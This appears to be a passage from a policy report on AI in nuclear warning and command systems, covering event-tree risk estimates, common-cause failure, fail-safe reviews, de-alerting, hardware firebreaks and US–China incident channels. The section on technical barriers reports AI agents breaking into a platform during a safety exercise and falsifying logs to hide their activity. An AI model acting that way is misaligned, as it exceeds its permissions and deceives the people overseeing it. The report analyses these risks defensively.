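| Leaders | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10, because they defer too |
| **Mistaken launches per year** | **1 in 10,000,000** | **3 in 10,000** |

The bottom row comes from multiplying the number of false reports by the three failure rates:

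independent: 1 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

linked: 1 × 1/100 × 3/10 × 1/10 = 3/10,000

The first arrangement exactly meets the suggested limit. The second leads to a mistaken launch about once in 3,300 years, which is 3,000 times the limit. Both have the same equipment, operators and leaders, and both keep a human in the loop.

The difference comes from common-cause failure, because the link to the AI weakens all three safeguards at once. Multiplying 1 in 100 by 1 in 100 is correct only if a mistake by the operators doesn't make a mistake by the leaders more likely. In an event tree, the probability on each branch depends on everything that has already happened, as the National Academies stress. The operators' probability of error should therefore be how often they accept a false report that the second sensor has failed to contradict. Such a report is harder to catch than an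 ordinary false alarm, so a military that tested its crews only on alarms where the other sensor showed nothing would put too low a number in the tree. If the operators accept the report, the leaders receive a warning that two sensors and a trained crew appear to support.

Research on automation gives reason to doubt the optimistic figures for human error. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a review of automation bias for risk analysts, cites clinical studies in which automated advice led doctors to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases, much closer to 1 in 10 than to 1 in 100. Adding people may not help much. In one set of experiments, teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had not flagged, perhaps because each member assumed that someone else had checked. Asking officers how they would behave is a poor substitute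 for testing them, since pilots in a flight simulator shut down an engine because of a false automated alert after saying beforehand that they would not.

Even a rare shared fault can break the limit. Suppose the safeguards are as good as in the independent column, except that one false report in 10,000 comes from a fault that defeats all of them, perhaps a corrupted database that the AI, the second sensor's software and the leader's briefers all use. This fault alone would cause a mistaken launch once in 10,000 years, 1,000 times the limit. Training the operators to catch ten times as many ordinary errors would make almost no difference, because the shared fault would still mislead them. Designers would have to show that such a fault defeats every safeguard less than once in ten million false reports.

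No single repair would bring the linked arrangement within the limit. If the operators became independent again and failed only 1 time in 100, the risk would fall thirtyfold but still be 100 times the limit. Restoring the second sensor's independence would cut the risk tenfold. This ranking may be more useful than the total risk, since it suggests spending money first on giving operators their own view of the source data. The National Academies similarly think that answering narrow questions about a country's own systems, such as whether its command communications work as intended, may help decision-makers more than estimating the overall risk of nuclear war.

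Even the independent arrangement would probably fail a full assessment, because a single kind of AI error uses up the whole allowance and leaves nothing for faulty chips, misread research rockets or unauthorised launches. In 1985 the NRC's advisory committee supported the principle that no single issue should account for more than about a tenth of any numerical objective. Under that principle, false AI reports would be allowed to cause no more than one launch in 100 million years.

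### Where the comparison with reactors breaks down

Reactor analysts have far more evidence to work with than analysts of nuclear command systems. Many plants use similar pumps and valves, so their failure records can be pooled. In 1988 the NRC asked every operator to look for weaknesses particular to its own plant, and by 1995 most had answered with a full risk assessment. The nine nuclear-armed states have different command systems, keep their failures secret and have no shared record of them. Updates to AI models make even a country's own records less useful.

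Reactor analysts also struggled to quantify human performance. In 1987 the advisory committee wanted a separate goal for how well people ran a plant, but admitted that nobody had developed one. The commissioners later agreed that good operation was vital, but that they could not quantify it like the other goals. This difficulty would matter much more for nuclear command, because operators and leaders are two of the three safeguards in the event tree above.

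**Adversaries.** Unlike a pump failure, an attack on a warning system can be planned. An adversary can study the system and attack the AI and the second sensor together in the middle of a crisis. Safeguards that had been independent for years would then fail for the same reason. The NRC left sabotage out of its 1983 goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk, and promised to keep that risk very low by other means. Analysts can use game theory to model an opponent's choices, but the results depend on how much they know about what the opponent wants and can do. If states followed the NRC and left out deliberate deception, their limit would cover only accidental faults, and a country could meet it while still being easy to deceive.

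A power company that suffers a meltdown loses its plant. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute argued that owners' financial interest would often lead them to demand more safety than the public did. Nuclear-armed states also want to avoid mistakes, but they think being able to launch quickly helps deter their enemies. A strict limit would require extra confirmation, which takes time, so they would see it as weakening deterrence.

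### Who would enforce the limit

The NRC does not license a reactor that fails to meet its requirements. Nuclear command has no known equivalent. In the United States, Strategic Command would be judging equipment it wants to use. GAO, Congress's auditor, investigated NORAD's warning computers in 1981, but it can only recommend changes.

Congress could set up a technical body with security clearances and the power to keep a system out of service. Its main job would be to challenge claims that safeguards fail independently. Any government that wanted to meet the limit could lower its estimated risk from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000,000 just by assuming this, and outsiders who saw only the final figure could not tell that it had done so.

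Such a body would answer, at least in part, to the president who commands the weapons, and the NRC's recent experience suggests that independence is hard to protect. POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) reports that an executive order of May 2025 gave the agency 18 months to rewrite its regulations, set deadlines for its licensing decisions and pressed it to weigh economic and national-security benefits alongside safety. Commissioner Bradley Crowell has told Congress that the agency has lost its most experienced people.

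Secrecy has become an issue even for civilian reactors. A recently completed NRC rule lets companies reuse test data from defence and energy department projects. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports objections that classified restrictions on the data could bypass independent civilian oversight. The NRC replies that it will still do its own reviews. A regulator of launch systems would have to work with classified data all the time.

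### Whether a state would accept it

For some countries, the easiest way to meet the limit might be to change when they are prepared to launch. In the linked arrangement, for example, leaders could be required to wait until separate detectors confirmed nuclear explosions on their territory. If those detectors wrongly confirmed 1 false warning in 10,000 (another invented figure), the risk would fall from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 100,000,000 a year. That is below the limit, and reaching it would not require changing the AI or improving how people perform.

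A performance-based rule would let a government choose this solution without a treaty ordering it to. But the United States has kept launch under attack as an option for decades, and a limit it could realistically meet only by giving up that option would amount to a ban. The same limit would demand much less of Britain, which can retaliate from a submarine at sea. Saltini and Pan expect that a country that feels weaker than its rivals may accept more risk from AI in return for speed. No nuclear-armed state supported even the General Assembly's 2025 resolution, which asked only for human control and voluntary reporting.

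They suggest that the United States and China first agree on objectives and lead research into how to estimate the risks, then bring in other countries. The research looks much easier to agree on than the limit. Experts from both countries could build event trees for a fictional command system and debate which safeguards were really independent, without revealing anything about their own countries' systems. A government could also adopt a limit privately. This would not reassure its rivals, but it would require its analysts to look for shared faults before an AI system entered service.

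Saltini and Pan accept that the project may fail, because states may be unable to estimate the risk with any confidence, or may find that the lowest risk they can achieve is still unacceptable. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. That criticism is fair, but a state that could not estimate its risk could not show that it met a numerical limit either.

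## Whether the probability of accidental nuclear war can be measured

In the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, no country has started a nuclear war, by mistake or on purpose. That record is the most direct evidence available about the risk, but it sets only a very loose limit on how high the risk could be.

Suppose the chance of a mistaken nuclear war is p in every year. The chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. That falls to 5% when pn reaches about 3. After n years without such a war, a statistician can say with 95% confidence only that:

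yearly risk < about 3 ÷ n

For 77 years, this bound is about 4% a year. It is only an upper limit, and a true risk of one in a billion a year would also fit the record. Saltini and Pan suggest a limit of 1 in 10,000,000 a year. Showing from experience alone that the risk was below that would take about 30 million years without a mistaken launch.

Counting each country separately lowers the bound to about 0.6% a year per country, because the nine nuclear-armed states have had the weapons for a combined total of roughly 500 years. That is still 60,000 times the proposed limit, so a better figure would require other evidence. This method also treats Soviet warning crews in 1983 and a British submarine today as repeated trials of the same thing.

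### Near misses as evidence

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Martin Hellman looks for evidence about the probability of accidental nuclear war in near misses, and uses Concorde to explain why. Concorde looked perfectly safe before July 2000 because no passenger had died in a crash, but its tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. In the fatal accident, a tyre burst, a tank ruptured, the fuel caught fire and the aircraft crashed. Analysts could have measured how often the first two steps occurred years before the crash.

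Hellman treats international crises as the early steps toward nuclear war. He thinks the risk is probably below 10% a year, because at that rate the world would have been very lucky to survive the 66 years from 1955 to 2021. He also thinks it is probably above 0.1% a year. At that rate, current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a nuclear war became likely. But those 66 years included one crisis as severe as the Cuban missile crisis, the Cuban crisis itself, so 1,000 years would include roughly 15, and he expects at least one of them to end in nuclear war. He therefore estimates the risk at 1% a year to the nearest power of ten, which means anywhere from a third of a percent to 3%. Over the 85-year life of a child born today, this adds up to a risk of between 25% and 92%.

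Hellman's lower bound depends heavily on how dangerous the 1962 crisis was. If such a crisis happens once every 66 years, a risk of 0.1% a year means that each crisis has about a 7% chance of ending in nuclear war. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war at between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100. If Kennedy meant nuclear war, his odds imply a yearly risk of 0.5% to 0.8%. Bundy's estimate implies a yearly risk of 0.015%, far below Hellman's lower bound.

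Hellman has good reason to think Bundy was too optimistic, because American officials did not know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes or that Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons. But this is not enough to calculate a probability. Hellman suggests there was around a 25% chance that one submarine would have used its torpedo, because one of the two officers involved reportedly wanted to. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett point out in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (2018) that in other accounts the submarine never came close to firing.

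Hellman's 1% estimate covers nuclear war from any cause, including a deliberate attack, so it cannot be compared directly with a limit on accidental launch.

### A fault tree for mistaken launch

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) gives a narrower estimate, covering only mistaken use of nuclear weapons by the United States or Russia. In its fault tree, a false alarm in calm times leads to a launch only if it is serious enough for a threat assessment conference, officers escalate it to a missile attack conference, and the leader decides to fire. In a crisis, officers may also escalate a routine alarm that they cannot explain before time runs out.

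| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Routine false alarms | 43 to 255 a year in the United States, 1977–83 |
| Serious false alarms | None in four of those years, two in each of the other three |
| US–Russian crisis | Assumed chance of 0% to 6% a year, most likely 2% |
| Alarm reaches the leader as a possible attack | One known case, in Russia in 1995 |
| Leader launches | No known case |

Barrett and colleagues ran the calculation 10,000 times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from plausible ranges. They did this once assuming that leaders might believe a false alarm at any time, and once assuming that leaders would believe one only during a crisis.

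| Yearly risk of a mistaken launch | Possible at any time | Possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

The top of the last range is 5,000 times the bottom. Even the bottom, 1 in 100,000, is 50 times the combined risk of two countries that each just met Saltini and Pan's limit. This model does not include AI.

The weakest input, as Barrett and colleagues acknowledge, is the probability that a leader would decide to launch. For an event that has never happened, they start by treating every probability from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then adjust for the cases in which it could have happened but did not. After n such cases, the average probability is 1 ÷ (n + 2), which is one in three for the single case of 1995. Most of this figure comes from the starting assumption, not from evidence about presidents.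 If leaders would launch only one time in 100, the estimated risk would fall roughly thirtyfold. Barrett and colleagues also warn that the model may understate the overall risk because it leaves out many ways the system could fail.

A similar rule understates the benefit of a better alarm filter. When false alarms become rarer, the estimated risk falls by a smaller percentage than the number of false alarms does, because analysts have fewer examples of officers correctly rejecting them.

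The data are also old, and Barrett and colleagues assume that the American alarm rates of 1977–83 still hold and that Russia's system works much like the American one. They note that NORAD has chosen not to release newer figures since the mid-1980s. They checked their result against history, but 37 years without a mistaken war could rule out only an average annual probability above 8%.

### Sixty incidents and no estimate

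Baum and colleagues later tried to cover every route to nuclear war, deliberate or not. They described 14 scenarios and listed 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War. They chose not to calculate a probability because they would have needed to know how close each incident came to nuclear war, and they thought any answer would be largely guesswork.

The combined risk depends heavily on that answer. If each of the other 59 incidents had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in nuclear war, the combined risk was about 6%, compared with about 95% if each had a 1 in 20 chance. The absence of nuclear war therefore gives good reason to reject only averages above about 1 in 20. Experts cannot narrow this range much. Baum and colleagues cite one study that found many incidents came quite close to nuclear war, and another that found no incident since 1945 had done so.

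### Which methods suit which questions

Congress ordered a study of such methods in its defence act for 2020, and the National Academies published the first part in 2023. The committee made no estimate of its own and concluded that a specific figure for the overall risk of nuclear war "may have little or no policy relevance" because the uncertainties are so large. It was more positive about narrower questions. The table summarises its view of the most relevant methods.

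| Question | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is nuclear war overall? | Order-of-magnitude estimate | Relies on intuition and has had little testing |
| How could a technical system fail? | Fault trees and event trees | Analysts may miss scenarios or links between failures |
| Would either side gain by striking first? | First-strike stability analysis | Considers only forces and their posture |
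| What might an adversary do? | Game theory and related models | Depends on knowing what the adversary wants, knows and has |
| Which option reduces the risk most? | Relative risk assessment | Usually needs an absolute estimate to start from |

The committee puts Hellman's method in the first row and does not consider it a probabilistic risk assessment, though it thinks the approach deserves further study. It cites Barrett and colleagues' fault tree as an example of a diagram that can support qualitative analysis. That seems the right use, since the diagram is more reliable than the 2% estimate it produces.

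The National Academies also warn that a risk analysis can increase uncertainty by uncovering a new way for the system to fail. A government with a numerical limit on the risk would need to protect analysts who discovered such a failure, because their discovery could raise the estimated risk above the limit.

### The numbers American warheads must meet

American nuclear weapons already have numerical safety limits, but for accidental detonation, not mistaken launch. The limits date from a letter that the defence official Carl Walske wrote on 14 March 1968, as Ullrich (2017), in *Turning Point*, records. A bomber carrying nuclear weapons had crashed near Thule in Greenland less than two months earlier. According to Elise Rowan's chapter in Minot's collection, the probability that a warhead detonates through a malfunction must not exceed:

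- 1 in 1,000,000,000 over its lifetime in normal conditions
- 1 in 1,000,000 if it is in an accident, such as a fire or a crash

The first limit is close to the one Saltini and Pan propose. If a country had 3,000 warheads that each lasted 30 years and only just met the first limit, one would detonate by itself about once in 10 million years.

An earlier limit had an explicit rationale. According to Hellman's *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, considered an accident risk acceptable if the expected deaths were comparable to those from hurricanes, tornadoes and earthquakes. Hellman doesn't necessarily agree with that standard, but critics can at least dispute its rationale, whereas Saltini and Pan don't explain their number.

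Engineers cannot test a billion warheads, but passive safety features let them claim very low probabilities of accidental detonation without underground tests and with only limited non-nuclear testing, according to Jason Weaver, an engineer at Sandia. A barrier keeps stray electricity away from the parts that would set off the explosion. It opens only to a signal so unusual that lightning or damaged wiring would almost certainly not produce it. In a fire, a component that the warhead needs in order to detonate fails before the barrier does. Engineers can examine the physics behind each of these safeguards.

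The limits leave out much of the risk. The one-in-a-million figure applies only once an accident has happened, so it does not cover how often bombers crash. Rowan found that the assessments include human error in manufacture and testing but may not include it for weapons in the field. Most importantly, the limits apply to a warhead that has not received the signals to arm and fire. They do not cover a warhead launched because of a false warning, which receives those signals and explodes as designed.

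The Pentagon also analyses unauthorised and inadvertent launches, including failures in command and control. Rowan could find no public description of the standard those results must meet. The four current safety standards in the Department of Defense's *DoDI 3150.02* (2024) are qualitative. One requires measures to prevent deliberate launches, except under emergency war orders or "when directed by competent authority". A president who orders a launch because of a false warning is a competent authority, so that launch would not breach the standard.

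### Testing parts instead of the whole

Analysts need far fewer trials if they test a system's parts separately. In the reactor-style event tree, the three independent safeguards fail once in 1,000, once in 100 and once in 100 false reports. By the rule of three, about 3,000, 300 and 300 trials without a failure, 3,600 in total, would support those figures, compared with 30 million for the whole chain. But this reduction is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, and testing them separately cannot show that they do.

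Tests of equipment can also miss how people will respond to it. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through three alarmed fences at an American site that stores bomb-grade uranium. According to the National Academies, the site had combined a new alarm system with an old one, and the combined system produced about ten times as many false alarms as before. They add that day-to-day security often differs from what inspectors see. A missile-warning crew may also be unusually careful when it knows it is in a trial.

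A computer could run 30 million simulated alerts fairly easily, but they may not resemble what the sensors will detect in service. If nobody thinks to simulate the Moon rising over Norway, a warning program can pass every test and still report the Moon as a missile attack. Running more of the same simulations would reduce random error but would not reveal this mistake.

Analysts often have to ask experts to estimate probabilities they cannot measure. Rowan describes an assessment of a naval procedure that estimated, without supporting evidence, that a trained operator had a one-in-a-million chance of pressing a power button at the wrong moment. It would take about three million trials without a mistake to support that figure. Expert guesses can still be useful, but multiplying several of them can make the result look far more precise than it is.

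It is especially hard to certify that software has a very low failure rate. Engineers can test many copies of a pump and count how many wear out, but every copy of a program has the same design mistakes, which stay hidden until a particular input triggers them. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing could not show that the most critical aircraft software met its required failure rate. Showing that a program fails less than once in a billion hours would take more than 100,000 years of test time.

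Using several different programs does not remove the problem. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written to the same specification. Each program used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor in a simplified missile-defence task. In a million tests, the programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their faults had been independent.

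Unlike testing, mathematical proof can show that a program follows its specification for every possible input. A government could prove, for example, that its software never reports high confidence unless a separate radar channel has confirmed the attack. This guarantee would be the nearest equivalent to the barrier in a warhead, because it would hold whatever output an AI model produced. The proof would not show that the radar was right or that the specification covered every danger.

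### What AI changes

Frequent updates to a warning model would multiply the testing it needs. If developers retrained the model weekly and assessors wanted 3,000 error-free trials of each version, the assessors would need 156,000 trials a year. They could reuse recorded sensor data for much of this, but they would need new trials to learn how crews reacted to the changes.

An adversary can make even an accurate failure rate misleading. A model that misreads one input in a million may be good enough if inputs arrive at random, but an adversary who finds an input it misreads can send that input every time. The National Academies warn that small changes in the data can cause large changes in a deep-learning system's results. Barrett and colleagues assume that false alarms arrive at random and at a constant rate, so their method cannot represent an adversary who chooses when to cause one.

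There are so few data from real crises that nobody can assume a model's peacetime error rate would hold in one. Crisis procedures could also make the same error more dangerous. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair's account that NORAD used to give, in effect, equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radar and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence. If similar rules still apply, an AI-written intelligence report that wrongly predicted an attack could supply one of the two signs, and a single false sensor reading would supply the other. A fault tree that included only the warning sensors would miss this route to a false alarm.

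### Comparing designs without trusting the total

Estimates of the probability can still help a government choose between two options, even when it cannot trust either estimate. Barrett and colleagues compared two ways to reduce the risk. In one, both countries keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, so leaders have longer to respond to a warning. In the other, both secretly take their forces off alert half the time.

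| Median yearly risk | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Off alert half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Submarines kept far away | 0.3% | 0.03% |

Moving the submarines does better under both assumptions, although the totals differ by up to a factor of ten. But the comparison depends on how Barrett and colleagues defined the options. If both countries stayed off alert almost all the time outside a crisis, the figure in the first column would fall to about 0.3%, the same as for moving the submarines.

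Comparing two risks works best when the unknown factor is the same for both. Suppose one display leads crews to pass on 30 times as many false warnings as another. If the president is equally likely to believe a false warning from either display, the first carries 30 times the risk, and we don't need to know how likely the president is to believe one. This is a good answer to the National Academies' point that estimating a relative risk usually requires estimating an absolute one. The comparison fails if the first display also makes the president more likely to believe the warning, as a polished AI briefing might.

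Looking for the weakest safeguard requires even less precision. People could see that burst tyres were puncturing Concorde's fuel tanks without knowing the aircraft's overall crash rate. Similarly, analysts could look for a single database or model that feeds several safeguards in a warning system, and fix it before agreeing on any probability.

Saltini and Pan accept that confident estimates may prove impossible, and suggest that the most important task for research may be to identify the limits of the available methods. On the evidence so far, no existing method could show that a country met a limit of 1 in 10,000,000 a year. But tests can refute a safety claim far more easily than they can prove one. If a military said that its crews passed on only one false warning in 1,000, three mistakes in 300 trials would be enough to reject the claim.

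## Fail-safe reviews, longer decision time and agreements between states

A government can lower its risk of a mistaken launch even if it cannot calculate that risk, and it does not have to grade each AI system first. It can ask independent experts to look for weak points, give its leaders more time to decide, or agree with its rivals on how to clear up misunderstandings.

| Measure | Can one country adopt it alone? | What could other countries check? | Failure it addresses |
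|---|---|---|---|
| Independent fail-safe review | Yes | That it took place, and any published summary | Hidden links between safeguards, tampering, unauthorised use |
| No launch on warning alone | Yes | Very little | Acting on a false warning |
| Lower alert levels | Yes | A good deal, with inspections | Acting on a false warning, unauthorised launch |
| Barriers between AI tools and nuclear systems | Yes | Very little | AI agents that exceed their role |
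| Emergency channel for AI incidents | No | Whether the other side answers | An AI accident that looks like an attack |
| Ban on attacks that AI starts against nuclear command | Yes, but a mutual ban is worth more | Little, and only after an attack | An AI accident that looks like an attack |
| Advance notice of missile launches | Yes | Most of it, because launches are visible | A harmless rocket that looks like an attack |
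| Reporting and audits | Yes | The published part | AI moving unnoticed into riskier roles |

### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes fail-safe reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews of nuclear weapons and related systems. They are meant to identify ways to prevent accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use.

In the early 1990s, a committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, reviewed American nuclear forces for the Pentagon. At the time, the crew of a missile submarine could launch without a code from ashore. The review led the Navy to fit the submarines with locks that a crew can open only with information sent with a launch order.

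Congress ordered another review in its defence act for 2022, about thirty years after Kirkpatrick's. The Pentagon said the review would cover the weapons, the command system and the warning system. The findings do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the reviewers looked at AI or whether the Pentagon fixed any problems they found.

In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for every country with nuclear weapons to conduct a new generation of fail-safe reviews designed with AI in mind. Isabelle Williams, who wrote the proposal, thinks AI may have undermined three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that the military can adequately test its technology. She also wants governments to find out where they already use AI, including in intelligence analysis, cyber operations and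 targeting. A review limited to NC3 would not have covered the chatbot that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo.

Gryazin suggests that reviewers test whether someone could corrupt the data or the output, whether it is clear who is responsible, and whether people can still interrupt an automated process. The Rome Declaration, which a meeting of Nobel laureates and other experts adopted in July 2026, also calls for such reviews, but it stresses the danger that AI could take control of nuclear forces or manipulate them. Information that is wrong by accident deserves at least as much attention, since it has caused most of the known false alarms.

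A fail-safe review could have found the weakness behind the false alarm of June 1980. Reviewers could have noticed that NORAD's routine test messages used the format of an attack report, even though nobody could have predicted which chip would fail.

However, a weakness may go unfixed even after a review finds it. NORAD requested a separate test computer, for example, but the request was not funded. Reviewers would need a way to force a decision, perhaps a rule requiring the defence secretary to either accept each recommendation or reject it in writing to Congress.

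Thirty years is also far too long between reviews of software that developers update every few months. A more realistic schedule would be a full review every few years and a smaller one whenever the military connects a new AI tool or uses an existing one for a new task.

### More time to decide

A false alarm about incoming missiles becomes evident within about half an hour, because no warheads land. Launch under attack requires the president to decide before then. A president who had ruled out launching on warning alone could wait, and would not need to know whether a satellite, a training tape or a language model had caused the alarm. Extra time therefore lowers the risk whatever the AI does. It also protects against common-cause failure, because a single fault that leads every sensor and adviser to report an attack still cannot produce an explosion.

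A president could adopt this policy by order, without a treaty. Other countries couldn't confirm it, but most of the benefit doesn't depend on their believing it, because the policy prevents mistaken launches by the president's own country.

A frightened president could abandon the policy in seconds. Lower alert levels are harder to reverse because they require physical work between the order and the launch. Technicians might have to return warheads to missiles, for example, which would take hours or days. The best-known false alarms lasted only minutes, so even a one-hour delay would have outlasted them.

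A good precedent is from September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert without waiting for a treaty. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced matching steps eight days later. The faulty chip of 1980 had twice led bomber crews to start their engines. The same fault could not have done so after Bush's decision, because crews no longer waited beside loaded bombers every day.

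Inspectors could verify some of these steps. Under New START, they checked how many warheads a missile carried, and similar procedures could confirm that it carried none. They could do little to verify a change of targets. In 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other's countries, but crews could restore the old targets within minutes, and neither side could see whether the other had changed them. India's UN resolution on nuclear danger, introduced annually since 1998, promotes both lower alert levels and changes of target, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Lowering alert levels would do far more than changing targets to prevent a mistaken launch.

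Extra time helps much less against a false belief that lasts. The outdated record of the school at Minab went uncorrected for years. If AI-written intelligence convinced a leader that an enemy would attack next week, the leader would have plenty of time and might still order a first strike. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) wants nuclear-armed states to move away from prompt retaliation and also to agree that the only purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. That agreement would address the first-strike problem, but it would be another promise that nobody could verify.

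### The deterrence objection

Critics of waiting argue that it exposes a country's forces and leaders. An enemy that expected no response until its warheads landed could plan to destroy the missile silos, cut communications and kill the president in one attack. If the plan looked promising enough, a policy meant to prevent accidental war could encourage the enemy to attack.

For the United States, the answer is much the same as for the dead-hand proposal. Launching sooner would not save the president's life. Submarines carry more than half of the country's deployed warheads, and the submarines at sea would survive, so the priority is to make sure that a lawful successor can send them orders.

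Countries with smaller or more exposed forces have more to lose by waiting. For decades China kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles and relied on hiding them, which suggests that a country can deter attack without being ready to fire in minutes. But American officials say that China is now building the ability to launch on warning. Su and colleagues explain that AI could encourage such a change, because a government may decide that waiting is too dangerous if it fears that a rival's AI will find its hidden forces or that its own sensors will miss a stealthy attack. If AI made submarines at sea easy to find, the best American answer to the objection would also become weaker.

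Lower alert levels could also lead to a race to rearm in a crisis. If two countries had stored their warheads apart from their missiles, each might hurry to put them back. This would look like preparation for an attack, and the side that finished first might be tempted to strike before the other was ready. A country can avoid most of this risk by lowering the alert level of its vulnerable missiles while keeping some submarines ready at sea. A submarine could still launch by mistake, so the country would also need a policy of not launching on warning.

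### Technical barriers

Extra time gives people a chance to discover that a warning is false, but it doesn't stop an AI agent from entering a system it wasn't meant to reach. Kimball proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation, and Gryazin wants several layers of firebreaks.

A one-way data link is a simple example. Its hardware lets data out of a sensor but carries nothing back, so no program that reads the data can alter the sensor, however capable it is. A switch that a person must move by hand similarly protects a connection that the military needs only occasionally.

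Barriers made only of software permissions are weaker. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A military that relied on an agent's own logs could miss a breach, so it would need to keep the records on a separate machine, where the agent cannot change them.

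Any nuclear-armed state could install such barriers now, and they would help whether the problem came from a hacker, a badly written instruction or a model pursuing its task recklessly. But foreign governments could verify almost nothing about them without access to the hardware. The barriers could also make communications less reliable, because one that blocks an AI agent might also block an emergency connection that commanders need after an attack.

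The bigger limitation is that false information can take a permitted route, so a one-way link would also carry a mistaken AI assessment to the president. Gryazin's minimum conditions address this more directly, since they require that leaders know when AI has generated an assessment, can challenge its assumptions and confidence, and have the time and authority to disregard it. Labelling the report about the Chinese ship as AI-generated might have prompted an earlier check.

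### What unverified agreements achieved in the Cold War

Rivals have often made useful agreements without being able to inspect each other. These include confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to make military activity more transparent and help rivals communicate. War on the Rocks (2026) compares the recent American-Chinese arrangements with these measures.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid miscalculation. The hotline did not remove the danger, and the United States still raised the alert level of its forces around the world in 1973. In 1972 the two countries agreed on rules to prevent dangerous incidents between their ships, and in 1987 they created nuclear risk reduction centres to exchange official messages. According to the European Council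 on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*, the American centre reassured the Kremlin on 11 September 2001 that the country's heightened defences were not aimed at Russia.

Agreements like these work best when both sides want to avoid the same accident and can see for themselves whether the other is complying. A captain can see how close a foreign ship comes, but no one outside a warning centre can see how an officer there treats an AI system's output.

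Such agreements also depend on continued goodwill. Under the Vienna Document, European and North American states, including Russia, share information about their armed forces and announce large exercises. In 2023, during its invasion of Ukraine, Russia said it would stop sharing this information. A broken pattern can itself serve as a warning, as War on the Rocks points out, but a government that needed the information still lacks it.

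A hotline is of limited use against a false missile warning. If an American president asked whether Russia had just launched its missiles, the Russian leader would say no either way. The answer becomes useful when it includes something the president can check, such as the planned path of a research rocket.

Advance notice is therefore better than a call during the alarm. The United States and Russia already tell each other about certain missile launches, as do China and Russia. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests a three-way agreement and a Chinese risk reduction centre to handle the notifications. China has rejected calls for new commitments, but it voluntarily gave notice of long-range missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026.

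Advance notice of launches can prevent false alarms like the one that reached Yeltsin in 1995, provided that the message gets to the radar crews. It would not have helped with the simulated attack of 1979 or the faulty chip of 1980, because there was no launch to announce. Gryazin proposes also giving notice of exercises involving autonomous systems. That could prevent an AI-based warning system from mistaking an unfamiliar exercise for preparations to attack, if its operators gave it the notices.

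### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI, but the talks went badly. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and turned the conversation to American export controls. Interest in talks revived in spring 2026, when both governments were alarmed that Anthropic's model Mythos could break into computer systems.

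In September 2026 the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match almost word for word. The evidence for the channel is therefore stronger than the evidence for the agreement on military AI that Bessent described in November. The two countries also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

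The United States and China left most of the practical questions open. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need technical staff to run the system and a threshold for alerting each other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November neither had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders get "a channel rather than a process" when they endorse such talks without capable agencies behind them.

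Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the Shenzhen summit, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He had been reluctant to add any guardrails in September, and he gave no details of the joint ones, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

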